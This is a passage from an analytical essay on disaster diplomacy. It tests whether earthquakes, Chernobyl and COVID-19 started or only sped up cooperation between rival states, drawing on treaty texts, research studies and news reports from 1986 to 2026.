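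The standard also makes success hard to find, because when relations thaw after a disaster, researchers can nearly always point to some earlier contact, as with Greece and Turkey in 2023. Trade links count as a pre-existing basis, so even grain sales between two states that had no talks would disqualify a case. The definition therefore partly explains why researchers find no new diplomacy. Kelman acknowledges that it is hard to decide where an analysis should start, and prefers to treat disaster diplomacy as a long process with many participants. That is sensible, but without a clear beginning, researchers can't test whether the diplomacy is new.

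Even so, the critics' argument shows only that disasters could have been decisive in many settlements between parties who were already talking. That is a more modest claim than popular accounts make, and the argument gives no reason to expect disasters to start talks between hostile governments.

### Agreements that outlast the emergency

If goodwill fades because nothing holds the parties to it, cooperation should last longer when they write it into a treaty or give it to a permanent agency. Environmental agreements, which deal with many of the same problems as disaster prevention, provide some evidence for this. *Does environmental peacemaking between states work?* (Ide, 2018) studies rivals that signed treaties on shared rivers or cross-border nature reserves, and includes only treaties with concrete provisions for exchange and cooperation.

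The statistical part covered 3,164 dyad-years (one pair of states in one year) between 1946 and 2010. Reconciliation was significantly more likely in the five years after two rivals signed such a treaty. Ide then compared 20 cases to see which combinations of conditions went with success, and checked the results in six case studies. In a later summary, *Environmental Peacemaking and Environmental Peacebuilding in International Politics*, Ide adds that a treaty can "lock in" a reconciliation that has already begun but has no effect if none has begun. It also helped if both countries were politically stable, cared about the environment and had cooperated on it before. Even then, the treaty was usually not the main reason for the reconciliation.

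These conditions closely resemble Kelman's, although Ide studied planned cooperation instead of emergencies. Governments may sign river treaties because they are already becoming friendlier, so the treaties could predict reconciliation without causing it. The case studies reduce this doubt but can't remove it. Ide also admits that some treaties exist only on paper.

Still, a treaty might slow the decay. A river commission has to keep meeting after news coverage ends, and its staff stay when ministers leave office. A new leader who wants to end the cooperation has to do so openly and give up whatever the country was getting from it. But a commission that manages water has no power over a disputed border, so the original quarrel can continue. Ide's literature review, *The impact of environmental cooperation on peacemaking*, finds that environmental cooperation is unlikely to lead to substantial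 integration between states or groups.

*Peace treaties' environmental provisions and conflict recurrence* (Böhmelt and Bakaki, 2026) examines a larger sample, 1,258 peace treaties signed between 1990 and 2020. Conflict broke out again after 85 of them, or just under 7%. Conflict was significantly less likely to return after treaties with environmental clauses, such as the 2016 Colombian agreement, which requires the government to draw up a national plan for irrigation and drainage.

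Böhmelt and Bakaki suggest that joint work on land and water lets former enemies correct their worst assumptions about each other and gives both sides something to lose if fighting resumes. They recognise that negotiators don't add clauses on such work at random, since parties who trust each other enough to plan irrigation may be less likely to fight anyway. They therefore used a model that jointly estimates which treaties contain the clauses and which treaties fail, allowing unmeasured factors to influence both. This helps, but the result depends on the model being right. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the treaties belong to a little over 100 peace processes. And the clauses can only work if governments carry them out.

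When one side will later want to break a promise, an outside enforcer may matter more than a shared project. The Aceh monitors had the power to enforce the agreement, and they stayed until the rebels had disarmed and the extra troops had withdrawn. By then neither side could easily reverse those steps. This arrangement comes closer to solving the problem in Sawada's model than goodwill would.

Joint preparation could also help by making damage more equal. If two neighbours build flood defences together, neither should expect a flood to leave it suddenly vulnerable to the other. Sawada's model does not include preparation, but Sawada warns in the conclusion that if only one rival invests heavily, the other might have a reason to attack before the work is finished.

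Some scholars expect international rules to make disaster cooperation more regular. Ruacan's *Natural Disasters, Principled Humanitarianism, and the Prospects for a New Solidarism* begins with Cyclone Nargis, which struck Myanmar in May 2008. The military government refused to let foreign aid in, and France wanted to invoke the "responsibility to protect", a doctrine that allows outside intervention against mass atrocities. China and several of Myanmar's neighbours saw this as a pretext for Western interference. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations then set up a joint body that mediated between the government and the outside world and helped UN aid workers enter.

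Ruacan sees signs that obligations are becoming firmer. The Sendai Framework, the UN's disaster plan for 2015 to 2030, treats disasters as problems that cross borders, and the UN's International Law Commission has drafted articles that imply a duty to accept help. In 2014 the Security Council went further and authorised aid deliveries into Syria without the government's consent.

Such rules could make it easier to accept a rival's help, because a government admits less weakness by following a general obligation than by asking for a favour. So far this is mostly a prediction. The Security Council had to keep renewing the Syrian arrangement, and Russia and China used the renewals to reduce the number of crossings. After the February 2023 earthquake, survivors in the rebel-held north-west still waited days for aid.

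## Disasters with someone to blame: Chernobyl and COVID-19

Nobody causes an earthquake, and survivors angry about weak buildings or slow relief usually blame their own government. The Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 and the COVID-19 pandemic harmed people in many countries, who could blame a foreign government for causing the disaster or hiding it. Blame reduces the kind of public sympathy that helped Greece and Turkey in 1999. It also gives the accused government a reason to withhold information that everyone else needs.

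On this reasoning, both disasters should have made relations worse. But five months after Chernobyl, the Soviet Union and its Western opponents signed two treaties on nuclear accidents. The United States and China took about three months to agree on a single UN resolution about the pandemic, and their relations kept getting worse.

### Soviet secrecy and the foreign reaction

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Civil defence officials urged their superiors to inform and evacuate people, but the Communist Party and the KGB worried more about their own legitimacy. The authorities evacuated the neighbouring town of Pripyat the next day and told the rest of the country nothing.

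On 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden found radioactive contamination that had not come from their reactors. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow about it but did not get an explanation. According to *They didn't want to believe that the irreparable had happened*, the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden threatened to go to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

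Soviet leaders could see that silence was becoming pointless. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) includes a transcript of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, discussing an announcement on 28 April. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, said the Americans would notice the explosion and the radioactive cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko wanted wording that would not cause too much anxiety. Soviet television broadcast a few sentences that evening.

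Officials elsewhere in the Soviet bloc learned more than the public did. On 29 April a confidential bulletin of the Bulgarian news agency BTA reported that radiation in Sweden had reached five times the normal level. The same issue carried a dispatch from Moscow saying that life in Kyiv was normal.

West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Kohl, criticised the delay, said it was an illusion to think anyone could conceal such an accident, and asked whether countries should have a duty to report the details (Los Angeles Times, 1986). On 5 May the leaders of the G7, the main Western industrial powers, offered medical and technical help and said each country was fully responsible for the safety of its own nuclear installations (Reagan Library, 1986). They also wanted a quick explanation and, according to Park, international inspection of other Soviet plants.

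Western governments had reasons to limit their criticism. The Japan Times (2017) found in declassified records that Japan, which hosted the meeting, removed the words "radiation" and "concerns" from a draft to protect its own energy policy. Countries with reactors presumably preferred the public to blame Soviet management rather than nuclear power, and they needed Soviet information to make that case.

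Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May, when he accused the West of an anti-Soviet campaign but also proposed an international system for reporting nuclear accidents. In August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a detailed account that concentrated on the operators' mistakes. The Politburo knew this account was incomplete. More than a dozen reactors of the same type were in service, and in July the head of the official investigation had told Politburo members that the reactors themselves were potentially dangerous (Savranskaya 2020, *Top Secret Chernobyl*, second volume).

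### What the treaties of 1986 require

A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted both treaties on 26 September 1986. Negotiators could work quickly because they built on voluntary guidelines the agency had already written on reporting accidents and on emergency help.

Under the 1986 *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a state that has an accident must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country the accident may physically affect what happened, when and where. It must then promptly share what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its protective measures, and send updates. Every member must keep a contact point available at all hours. If the treaty had been in force in April 1986, the Soviet government's two days of silence about Chernobyl would have broken it.

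The duty to report an accident applies only if radioactive material may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety, and the government that had the accident is usually the first to judge this. The treaty does not list nuclear weapons among the facilities and activities it covers, so reporting a weapons accident is voluntary, although the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would report one. The treaty does not require a government to inform its own citizens or admit inspectors. It sets no penalty for failing to report, and governments can opt out of binding dispute settlement.

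The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires even less. A state may ask any other member for help, and that member must answer promptly but can refuse. No state has to request or accept help. Members must tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could make available.

Its other terms address several worries that have led governments to refuse an enemy's help, by limiting what a rival can learn, control or boast about. The receiving country directs the work on its territory. The helpers must protect confidential information, stay out of domestic affairs, and try to coordinate with their hosts before making public statements.

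Each treaty needed the consent of only three states and took effect thirty days after the third consented. According to the IAEA, the notification treaty entered into force on 27 October 1986, six months after the accident. The assistance treaty followed on 26 February 1987. The Soviet Union ratified both within months, and the United States did so in 1988.

### What the accident added to the US-Soviet thaw

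Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and met President Ronald Reagan in Geneva that November. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. By April the thaw had stalled. American aircraft bombed Libya, a Soviet partner, and Moscow called off a meeting of foreign ministers.

Relations did not improve in the weeks after the accident. The Soviet government declined Reagan's offer of official help, but it let in Robert Gale, an American bone marrow specialist whose trip a businessman had arranged. Reagan criticised Soviet secrecy in a radio address. At the end of May he announced that the United States would no longer observe the limits in SALT II, an arms treaty it had never ratified. In August the FBI arrested a Soviet physicist in New York, and a week later the KGB arrested an American journalist in Moscow.

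Even so, Gorbachev and Reagan met in Reykjavik in October 1986 and agreed in December 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. Chernobyl may have helped by making nuclear war easier to imagine. Gorbachev wrote twenty years later that the accident had opened his eyes like nothing else. It also discredited officials who hid problems, which helped his policy of openness at home. In September 1986 Soviet negotiators in Stockholm accepted foreign inspections of military exercises on their territory, which their government had long resisted.

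But Gorbachev had already proposed on-site inspections and the abolition of nuclear weapons in January, so neither idea came from the accident. The missile treaty depended more on his decision in early 1987 to stop linking it to limits on American missile defence. The accident most likely strengthened his convictions and weakened his opponents, which would make it a modest influence on the thaw. It mattered much more for nuclear safety. Voluntary guidelines had existed for over a year, but governments made them law only after the accident.

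### The Convention on Nuclear Safety and compliance since

The 1986 treaties deal with what governments do after an accident. Governments took until June 1994 to agree on a treaty on preventing accidents, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which entered into force in October 1996. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each member must separate its nuclear regulator from the bodies that promote nuclear power, assess the safety of its plants and prepare for emergencies. Members also report to each other and answer questions at review meetings, normally every three years. The treaty contains no detailed technical standards and no penalties.

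The Cold War had ended by then. In the United Nations' *Moscow Summit Declaration on Nuclear Safety and Security*, the G7 leaders and Russia's president said that its end and Russia's reforms had made real cooperation on nuclear safety possible. By their account, political change allowed technical cooperation, as it did between Greece and Turkey.

Countries with reactors generally submit their reports, which is their easiest duty, but they have been less willing to accept expensive ones. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have pushed operators to upgrade old plants towards the standard for new ones. The United States and Russia both opposed it, and in 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration.

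A radioactive release in 2017 exposed a gap in the duty to notify. Monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that autumn, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia runs the Mayak reprocessing plant. Russia denied that there had been an accident. Even if the scientists were right, Russia might not have had to report the release, because the amounts that reached other countries were harmless. The treaties also offer little guidance for a plant captured in war, such as Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, which Russian troops seized in March 2022.

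### How the United States and China turned to accusation

Relations between the United States and China were already worsening before COVID-19. The two countries had been in a tariff war since 2018, and contacts between their health agencies had shrunk. Reuters found that the US Centers for Disease Control had cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14 in the three years before the pandemic.

Even so, the first exchanges were cooperative. On 3 January 2020 the head of China's disease control agency told his American counterpart about an outbreak in Wuhan. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, and the two governments signed a partial trade deal four days later. On 24 January President Donald Trump thanked China for its "efforts and transparency". In February the State Department helped deliver almost 18 tons of donated medical supplies to China.

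The praise was premature. Police in Wuhan had reprimanded a doctor for warning colleagues about the disease, and Chinese officials did not publicly confirm until 20 January that it spread between people.

The tone changed in March, when the virus was spreading quickly in the United States. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan, and Trump began to call it the "Chinese virus". Gowan notes in *The UN at Crossroads of COVID-19* that by early April the two governments were already at odds over the virus's origin and China's early response. Trump suspended American funding for the World Health Organization (WHO) that month and said in May that the United States would leave it.

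Both governments had something to gain at home from the quarrel. Trump faced an election and a rising death toll, while many Chinese people were angry about the doctor's treatment. This resembles diversionary conflict, with accusations instead of force, but each government also had real complaints, so their motives are hard to establish. American opinion of China had also worsened before the pandemic. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose 13 points between 2018 and 2019, from 47% to 60%, and another 13 points to 73% by July 2020.

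The United States and China also competed over vaccines. In May 2020 President Xi Jinping promised to make any Chinese vaccine a "global public good", and Chinese companies exported large quantities in 2021 while the United States at first kept most of its supply. American prosecutors accused two Chinese hackers of probing the networks of firms that were developing vaccines and treatments. Reuters revealed in 2024 that US military officials had put damaging China's reputation ahead of vaccinating an ally's population, secretly using fake social media accounts to discredit the Chinese vaccine in the Philippines.

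The quarrel over the virus's origin continued long after the emergency. In April 2025 the White House published a web page blaming a laboratory leak, and later that month the Chinese government suggested that the virus might have emerged in the United States. WHO's advisers said in June that China had still not given them all the early data they requested, and that they could not rule out any of the main explanations.

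### The ceasefire appeal

On 23 March 2020 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked warring parties everywhere to stop fighting so that health workers could deal with the pandemic. Governments and armed groups in more than 14 countries began ceasefires in response, according to Rustad, Nygård and Methi (2020), in *Are the Coronavirus Ceasefires Working?*

France and Tunisia drafted a Security Council resolution to support him. China wanted the text to mention WHO, and the United States did not. American diplomats wanted a reference to transparency, which China opposed. On 8 May the United States blocked a draft that had seemed close to approval, as Inter Press Service reported in *US Pulls the Plug on a UN Global Cease-Fire Resolution* (2020). The French research centre Institut Montaigne suspected that the quarrel over WHO hid a more practical worry that a ceasefire would restrict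 American and Russian counter-terrorism operations.

The Council reached agreement on 1 July, 100 days after Guterres's appeal, by dropping the disputed references. All 15 members voted in favour, according to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 1 July 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (2020). They called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days but exempted operations against Islamic State, al-Qaeda and other groups the Council considers terrorist.

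Ide (2021), in *COVID-19 and armed conflict*, examined nine countries in the first six months of 2020. Fighting declined temporarily in four and increased in five. The University of Melbourne's *Coronavirus escalated armed conflicts in several war-torn countries* lists the five as India, Iraq, Libya, Pakistan and the Philippines, which leaves Afghanistan, Colombia, Thailand and Yemen as the four. Ide found little health diplomacy behind the declines. Governments and rebels mostly held back because the pandemic disrupted their logistics or because they wanted popular support. Where fighting increased, armed groups or governments took advantage of weakened states or the world's inattention.

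A count of nine countries can't show what would have happened without the virus. In *The Effect of the Covid-19 Pandemic on Global Armed Conflict*, Mehrl and Thurner (2021) compared the spread of the disease and the timing of lockdowns with daily records of battles around the world. They found no overall effect on fighting. Lockdowns increased fighting in the Middle East, while reported combat fell in Southeast Asia and the Caucasus as the disease spread. Some of that fall may be due to fewer reporters in the field. The individual cases are also uncertain. Ide lists the Philippines among the countries where conflict escalated, but researchers writing for Good Authority saw little or no change in the daily number of violent events there.

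Most of the armed groups that had welcomed Guterres's appeal were fighting again within months, according to International Crisis Group's *The World's Conflicts Didn't Take a Pandemic Break* (2023). One reason it gives is that COVID-19 did not kill or disable enough people to stop an army. Yemen recorded about 12,000 COVID-19 cases in three years, surely an undercount, but more than 200,000 cases of cholera in 2020 alone. Each side in Yemen blamed the other for spreading the virus. After Myanmar's 2021 coup, a UN envoy tried to persuade the military and its opponents to fight the disease together, but soldiers targeted doctors and nurses, whom the military accused of leading the resistance.

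### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The United States took no part. Trump had ordered a second withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office that January, and it took effect a year later. China supported the agreement and promised WHO another $500 million over five years.

The agreement is still not in force, and governments cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments developed from them. In May 2026 they extended the talks for up to a year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations on Pathogen Access and Benefit*. Richer countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Poorer countries would then hand over their data with no guarantee of receiving the resulting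 vaccines, as the Hindustan Times explained in *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*.

A round in September ended without consensus, and some delegates saw no reason to hurry when so much was at stake (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After another round in November, governments repeated that they aimed to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement, compared with three for each of the nuclear treaties.

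Blame does not explain this delay very well. The annex negotiators are arguing about who will get medicines in the next pandemic, not about who caused the last one, and the United States and China are not the main opponents in the talks.

### Whether blame or cost prevents cooperation

The earlier SARS epidemic helps to separate the possible explanations. Chinese officials concealed the extent of SARS, also a coronavirus disease, for months in 2002 and 2003, and foreign governments criticised them for it. China and the United States were on fairly good terms at the time, and they expanded their joint work on infectious diseases afterwards. In 2005 WHO's members revised the International Health Regulations to require governments to report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it.

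| | Chernobyl | SARS | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | On the Soviet government | On the Chinese government | On China, which accused the United States in return |
| Secrecy | Two days about the accident, years about the reactor's design | Several months | Weeks at first; some early data still missing |
| Prior trend | A year of improvement, then a setback | Fairly good relations | Worsening since 2018 |
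| Main remedy | A duty to report, at little cost | A duty to report, at little cost | Sharing evidence, pathogens and vaccines, at high cost |

Foreigners blamed a government in all three cases, so blame alone cannot explain why the United States and China cooperated after SARS but not after COVID-19. Relations between the two countries were better in 2003, which probably helped. SARS also killed fewer than 800 people worldwide and none in the United States, so American leaders were under much less pressure to accuse anyone.

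Whether rivals cooperate after a disaster also depends on what they would have to accept or give up, apart from how good their relations are. The United States and Russia were bitterly divided over Ukraine in 2015, yet they opposed the Swiss amendment together because neither wanted the obligation. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus within weeks, which helped laboratories everywhere and did not put China at a disadvantage. But the Chinese government has withheld many records of the earliest cases, which could support a claim that it was at fault.

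Blame probably does much of its damage by making disclosure riskier for governments. In Vienna, Soviet scientists admitted the operators' errors but not the design faults for which the state was responsible. The Soviet government had little to gain from hiding the accident itself once Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Foreign scientists have no comparable way to reconstruct the first weeks of the outbreak in Wuhan, so the Chinese government can still protect itself by withholding the records.

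## Earthquakes amid hostility, 2023 to 2026

Earthquakes struck Turkey and Syria in February 2023, Myanmar in March 2025 and Venezuela in June 2026, all countries whose governments were at odds with a neighbour, with much of their region or with their own citizens. Nobody could blame a rival for the earthquakes. They are the newest tests of Kelman's rule that a disaster can speed up a reconciliation but not start one.

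The Greek-Turkish thaw of 2023 showed why researchers should decide what counts as a pre-existing basis before they look at the outcome. They could require, for example, that officials of the two sides had met or agreed on a practical step towards better relations in the twelve months before the disaster. This test is narrower than Kelman's definition but easier to check.

### Armenia's aid to Turkey

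Turkey closed its land border with Armenia in April 1993 to support Azerbaijan during the first war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region of Azerbaijan where most people were Armenian. Turkey and Armenia have never had diplomatic relations. Turkey also rejects Armenia's description of the Ottoman massacres of Armenians from 1915 as genocide.

Relations between Turkey and Armenia were improving before the earthquakes. Each government had appointed a special envoy in December 2021, and in July 2022 the envoys agreed to open the border to citizens of third countries. Erdoğan and Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, met in Prague that October. Under the twelve-month threshold, there was clearly an existing basis for diplomacy.

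On 11 February 2023, while Greek and other foreign rescuers were still searching the ruins, five Armenian trucks carried aid into Turkey over the Margara bridge. No one had used the crossing for thirty years. Armenia's foreign minister, Ararat Mirzoyan, flew to Ankara four days later, and he and his Turkish counterpart agreed to repair a ruined medieval bridge on the border.

The crossing then closed again. In the spring of 2023 Turkey barred Armenian airlines from its airspace because Yerevan had put up a monument to the Armenians who assassinated Ottoman officials after the massacres. That September Azerbaijan took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh by force, and more than 100,000 Armenians fled. This ended the conflict over which Turkey had closed the border, but Turkey still wanted Armenia to sign a peace treaty with Azerbaijan before reopening it.

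Pashinyan visited Istanbul in June 2025, and in August Armenia and Azerbaijan initialled a treaty in Washington. At the end of the year, Turkey and Armenia agreed to simplify visas for people with diplomatic and official passports. Their border was still closed to ordinary traffic, three and a half years after the envoys had agreed to open it to some travellers.

Azerbaijan had more influence on the border than the earthquake did, but the earthquake did set a precedent for sending aid across it. In March 2025 Turkey opened the Margara crossing for about ten days so that Armenia could send aid to Syria. The two governments had found a way to let relief through without settling anything else, which helps survivors but is not what advocates of disaster diplomacy hope for.

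### Arab governments and Assad

The earthquakes also killed about 6,000 people in Syria, where President Bashar al-Assad had been fighting a civil war since 2011. The Arab League had suspended Syria that year for violently suppressing protests, and several Arab governments had supported Assad's opponents.

Some of them had already begun restoring ties. The United Arab Emirates reopened its embassy in Damascus in 2018 and received Assad in March 2022. Jordan's king spoke to him by phone in 2021. Egypt and Saudi Arabia were more cautious, although Saudi intelligence officials had reportedly been in contact with Damascus.

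Arab governments restored ties with Syria faster after the earthquakes. Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, telephoned Assad on 7 February, and a Saudi aid plane landed in Aleppo a week later, the first in more than a decade. The Jordanian and Egyptian foreign ministers visited Damascus before the end of the month. On 7 May the Arab League readmitted Syria, and Assad attended its summit in Jeddah twelve days later.

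The earthquake gave these governments an acceptable reason for visits that might otherwise have looked like forgiveness. But it was not the only cause, especially for Saudi Arabia, which agreed in March, after two years of talks, to restore relations with Iran, Assad's main regional ally. The Saudi government would probably have approached Assad anyway, perhaps some months later.

Arab governments wanted Assad to stop the trade in captagon, an illegal amphetamine that Syria exported in huge quantities, and to let refugees return safely. He did little about either. When rebels advanced on Damascus in late 2024, no Arab government sent forces to defend him, and he fled to Moscow on 8 December.

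Assad's fall makes the long-term effect hard to judge. Syria kept the Arab League seat it had regained in 2023, and its new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, attended a summit in Cairo three months after Assad fell. But Arab governments had readmitted Syria because they expected Assad to stay in power, and most of what they wanted from him became irrelevant when he left. They dealt with Sharaa because he had won. If the League had still been excluding Syria in December 2024, it would very likely have readmitted it soon afterwards.

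Turkey and Assad's government did not reconcile after an earthquake devastated both countries in February 2023, although recent talks and shared losses had made reconciliation seem promising. Their defence ministers had met in Moscow five weeks before the earthquake, and their foreign ministers met there in May. But Assad wanted Turkish troops out of northern Syria before he would meet Erdoğan, Turkey kept them in place, and the two presidents did not meet. Turkey became friendly with the Syrian government only after rebels, some of whom it had supported, took Damascus.

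### The truces in Myanmar

A magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck central Myanmar on 28 March 2025 and killed more than 3,700 people, according to the military government. The army had seized power in 2021 but had since lost large areas of the country to ethnic armed groups and to militias that supported the National Unity Government, a shadow government of politicians the army had overthrown.

Several of the army's opponents announced pauses before the army did. The National Unity Government announced a two-week pause in offensive operations in the affected areas from 30 March, and the Three Brotherhood Alliance of ethnic armies declared a month-long pause on 1 April. The head of the junta, Min Aung Hlaing, initially said that military operations would continue, but on 2 April he declared a truce until the 22nd, which the army later extended to the end of June.

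Nobody monitored the truces, and all of them allowed the fighters to defend themselves. By 11 April the UN human rights office had received reports of at least 120 attacks by the army since the earthquake, more than half of them after its own truce was due to begin. By 29 April the count was 243, including 171 air strikes, and more than 200 civilians had reportedly died. On 12 May an air strike on a school in the Sagaing region killed about twenty children. The army's opponents kept fighting too, and in early April they captured the western town of Falam.

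A statistical study that recorded only truce declarations, and not attacks, would therefore count Myanmar in April 2025 as a success. The army had a good reason to declare a truce without observing it. On 3 April, the day after announcing the truce, Min Aung Hlaing flew to a regional summit in Bangkok, one of his few trips abroad since the coup.

Fighting did decline between the army and some ethnic groups on the Chinese border, but talks with them had begun before the earthquake. The Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army, a member of the Brotherhood, had signed a truce in January 2025 under pressure from China. In April it handed the city of Lashio back to the junta while Chinese monitors watched. The Ta'ang National Liberation Army, another member, had also negotiated in China before the earthquake, and it accepted a truce in October 2025 after the army retook some of its towns.

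This fits the rule about a pre-existing basis very well, but China accounts for both the talks and the truces. It controlled the border trade these groups depended on and could threaten to cut it off. The National Unity Government had no such patron and no talks with the army. In December 2025 and January 2026 the junta held elections without its main opponents, which a military-backed party won, and the war continued.

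### Venezuela after Maduro

On 24 June 2026 two earthquakes, of magnitudes 7.2 and 7.5, struck northern Venezuela 39 seconds apart. The official death toll was 6,509 on 24 August, when the government last updated it. Semana's *Venezuela habría ocultado miles de muertes tras los terremotos* reports that the true number may be far higher. The US Geological Survey's model projects an average of 53,000 deaths, with an 81% chance of more than 10,000.

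Venezuela had been isolated since July 2024, when electoral officials declared President Nicolás Maduro re-elected and much of Latin America rejected the result. In a single day, he withdrew Venezuela's diplomats from seven countries, including Argentina, Chile and Peru (Patrick, 2026, *Venezuela earthquakes draw aid from governments that cut ties with Caracas*). Several governments that had lost relations with him offered help within hours of the earthquakes.

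By then Maduro was in an American prison. US forces had captured him in Caracas on 3 January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, had taken over as interim president. According to the Peruvian newspaper Gestión, President Trump recognised her and restored diplomatic relations. La Nueva's *El Gobierno analiza la situación en Venezuela* reports that an American chargé d'affaires, John Barrett, has worked in Caracas since April.

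After the earthquakes, American officials announced immediate aid and coordinated rescue work directly with Rodríguez. That was a sharp change from 1999, when President Hugo Chávez turned down American help after catastrophic floods. But the change had already come in January, before the earthquakes, and the United States was helping a government it supported.

The legitimacy of this thaw is also doubtful under Kelman and Gaillard's test, which is whether the parties really want closer relations. Rodríguez governs under strong pressure from Trump, according to La Nación's *Tras 17 años de ruptura, Venezuela e Israel acuerdan establecer mecanismos*. Foreign soldiers have just removed the previous president, and the government may be cooperating because it is afraid to refuse.

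### New contacts with Chile, Argentina and Israel

Chile moved fastest. President José Antonio Kast called Rodríguez the day after the earthquakes to offer rescue teams. That weekend a deputy minister, Máximo Pavez, said that "humanitarian diplomacy" could lead to stable relations. The two governments announced on 30 July that they would resume consular relations, and they formalised the agreement a week later. *No vuelven las embajadas* (Buitrago, 2026) explains that the agreement covered services for citizens and did not bring back embassies or ambassadors.

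Kast had his own reason to want an agreement. He had promised voters that he would deport irregular migrants, and he repeatedly called relations with Venezuela "essential" for deportation flights, according to Infobae's *Chile y Venezuela formalizaron el reinicio de sus relaciones consulares* (2026). Chile had more than 75,000 pending expulsion orders, over half of them for Venezuelans, and it could not easily fly people to a country that would not receive them. ABC Color's *Consulados y migración, retos de la recomposición de relaciones* (2026) reports that in September Chile began accepting an emergency travel document issued by Caracas so that Venezuelans with expired passports could leave.

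Kast and Rodríguez met in New York that month. Chile reopened its consulates in Caracas and Puerto Ordaz on 19 October, as Últimas Noticias' *Consulados chilenos en Venezuela reanudan atención en medio de normalización de relaciones* reports. Venezuela was slower to restore consular services. Days before the reopening, its consulate in Santiago was still not serving the more than 700,000 Venezuelans in Chile, according to Swissinfo's *Chile anuncia apertura en Venezuela de sus consulados*.

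Argentina gave more help but made less diplomatic progress. Its relief contingent stayed for 18 days, made more than 230 patrols and produced 210,000 litres of drinking water. On 2 July the Buenos Aires Herald's *Pablo Quirno says Venezuela aid could help restore ties between both governments* (2026) reported that Caracas had agreed to let Argentina set up a consular office, and that Quirno, Argentina's foreign minister, hoped the aid could help restore ties. In August Venezuela let Argentine aircraft use its airspace again.

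The optimism had gone by September. Argentine officials told Canal 26 that they had no plan to reopen the embassy in Caracas and that full relations would be difficult until Venezuela restored democracy (*El Gobierno puso condiciones para normalizar las relaciones diplomáticas con Venezuela*, 2026). Venezuela was also still holding Germán Giuliani, an Argentine lawyer it had detained in May 2025.

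It is unclear how new the Argentine contacts were. According to La Nueva, a senior official told the broadcaster TN that the consular missions sent after the earthquakes were an important step toward ending an estrangement that began in 2024. But Diario de Cuyo's *El Gobierno no prevé reabrir la embajada en Venezuela* reports that Argentina had begun some dialogue with Caracas once Rodríguez took over, in line with American policy.

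The Israeli mission was the most surprising. Chávez had broken off relations with Israel in January 2009 over its offensive in Gaza, and he and Maduro remained hostile. After the earthquakes, Venezuela's small Jewish community put the two governments in touch, and Rodríguez publicly thanked Chief Rabbi Isaac Cohen for his help. i24NEWS's *Venezuela thanks Israel for quake aid in rare gesture* reports that a diplomat and a general from the Israeli army's civil defence branch led the advance team. About 30 Israelis then assessed which damaged buildings could be saved. Venezuela admitted an Israeli general despite having no diplomatic relations with Israel, whereas Pakistan refused to admit Indian helicopter crews in 2005 even during peace talks.

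On 11 August the two foreign ministers announced that this technical cooperation would continue and that their countries would set up a way to provide consular services to each other's citizens. Unión Radio's *Ministro de exteriores de Israel califica acercamiento con Venezuela* calls it the first official channel between them since 2009. The two countries did not restore diplomatic relations.

Iran's decline as Venezuela's ally explains much of this. Venezuela had sent Iran protest notes in the weeks before the agreement, according to El País' *Tras 17 años de ruptura, la caída de Maduro y dos sismos*. The opening to Israel also drew little political opposition. Semana's *Giro histórico en Venezuela* (2026) reports that about a hundred of Maduro's supporters burned American and Israeli flags on 24 July at a protest against Rodríguez's approach to Washington.

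### What the Venezuelan earthquakes added

Maduro's removal is the obvious alternative explanation for all three contacts, and it would also explain openings that had less to do with relief. Peru's new president, Keiko Fujimori, announced during the summer that her country was resuming relations. The Dominican Republic reopened its consulate in Caracas on 1 October, according to Infobae's *Reabre el Consulado de República Dominicana en Venezuela* (2026). On 28 October Rodríguez received new ambassadors from the European Union, Switzerland, Egypt and Vietnam, according to Infobae's *Venezuela recibió las cartas credenciales de los embajadores de la Unión Europea* (2026).

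The timing still suggests that the earthquakes played some role. Maduro had been gone for almost six months when they struck, but Chile's agreement came five weeks after them and Israel's seven weeks after. Kast had been in office only since March, so he might have reached an agreement by the autumn anyway. Israel had no comparable need for one, and its officials would have had fewer reasons to visit Caracas without an invitation to inspect buildings. The earthquakes probably brought the Chilean agreement forward by months, and Israel might not have reached one in 2026 without them.

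The same disaster struck the same Venezuelan government in all three cases, so the earthquakes cannot explain why the results differed. Chile needed Venezuela to take back deported migrants, and it reopened two consulates. Argentina wanted elections and a prisoner's release, which Rodríguez had not granted, and its embassy stayed shut. The amount of aid does not predict the outcome either, since Argentina sent a large contingent and Israel about 30 people.

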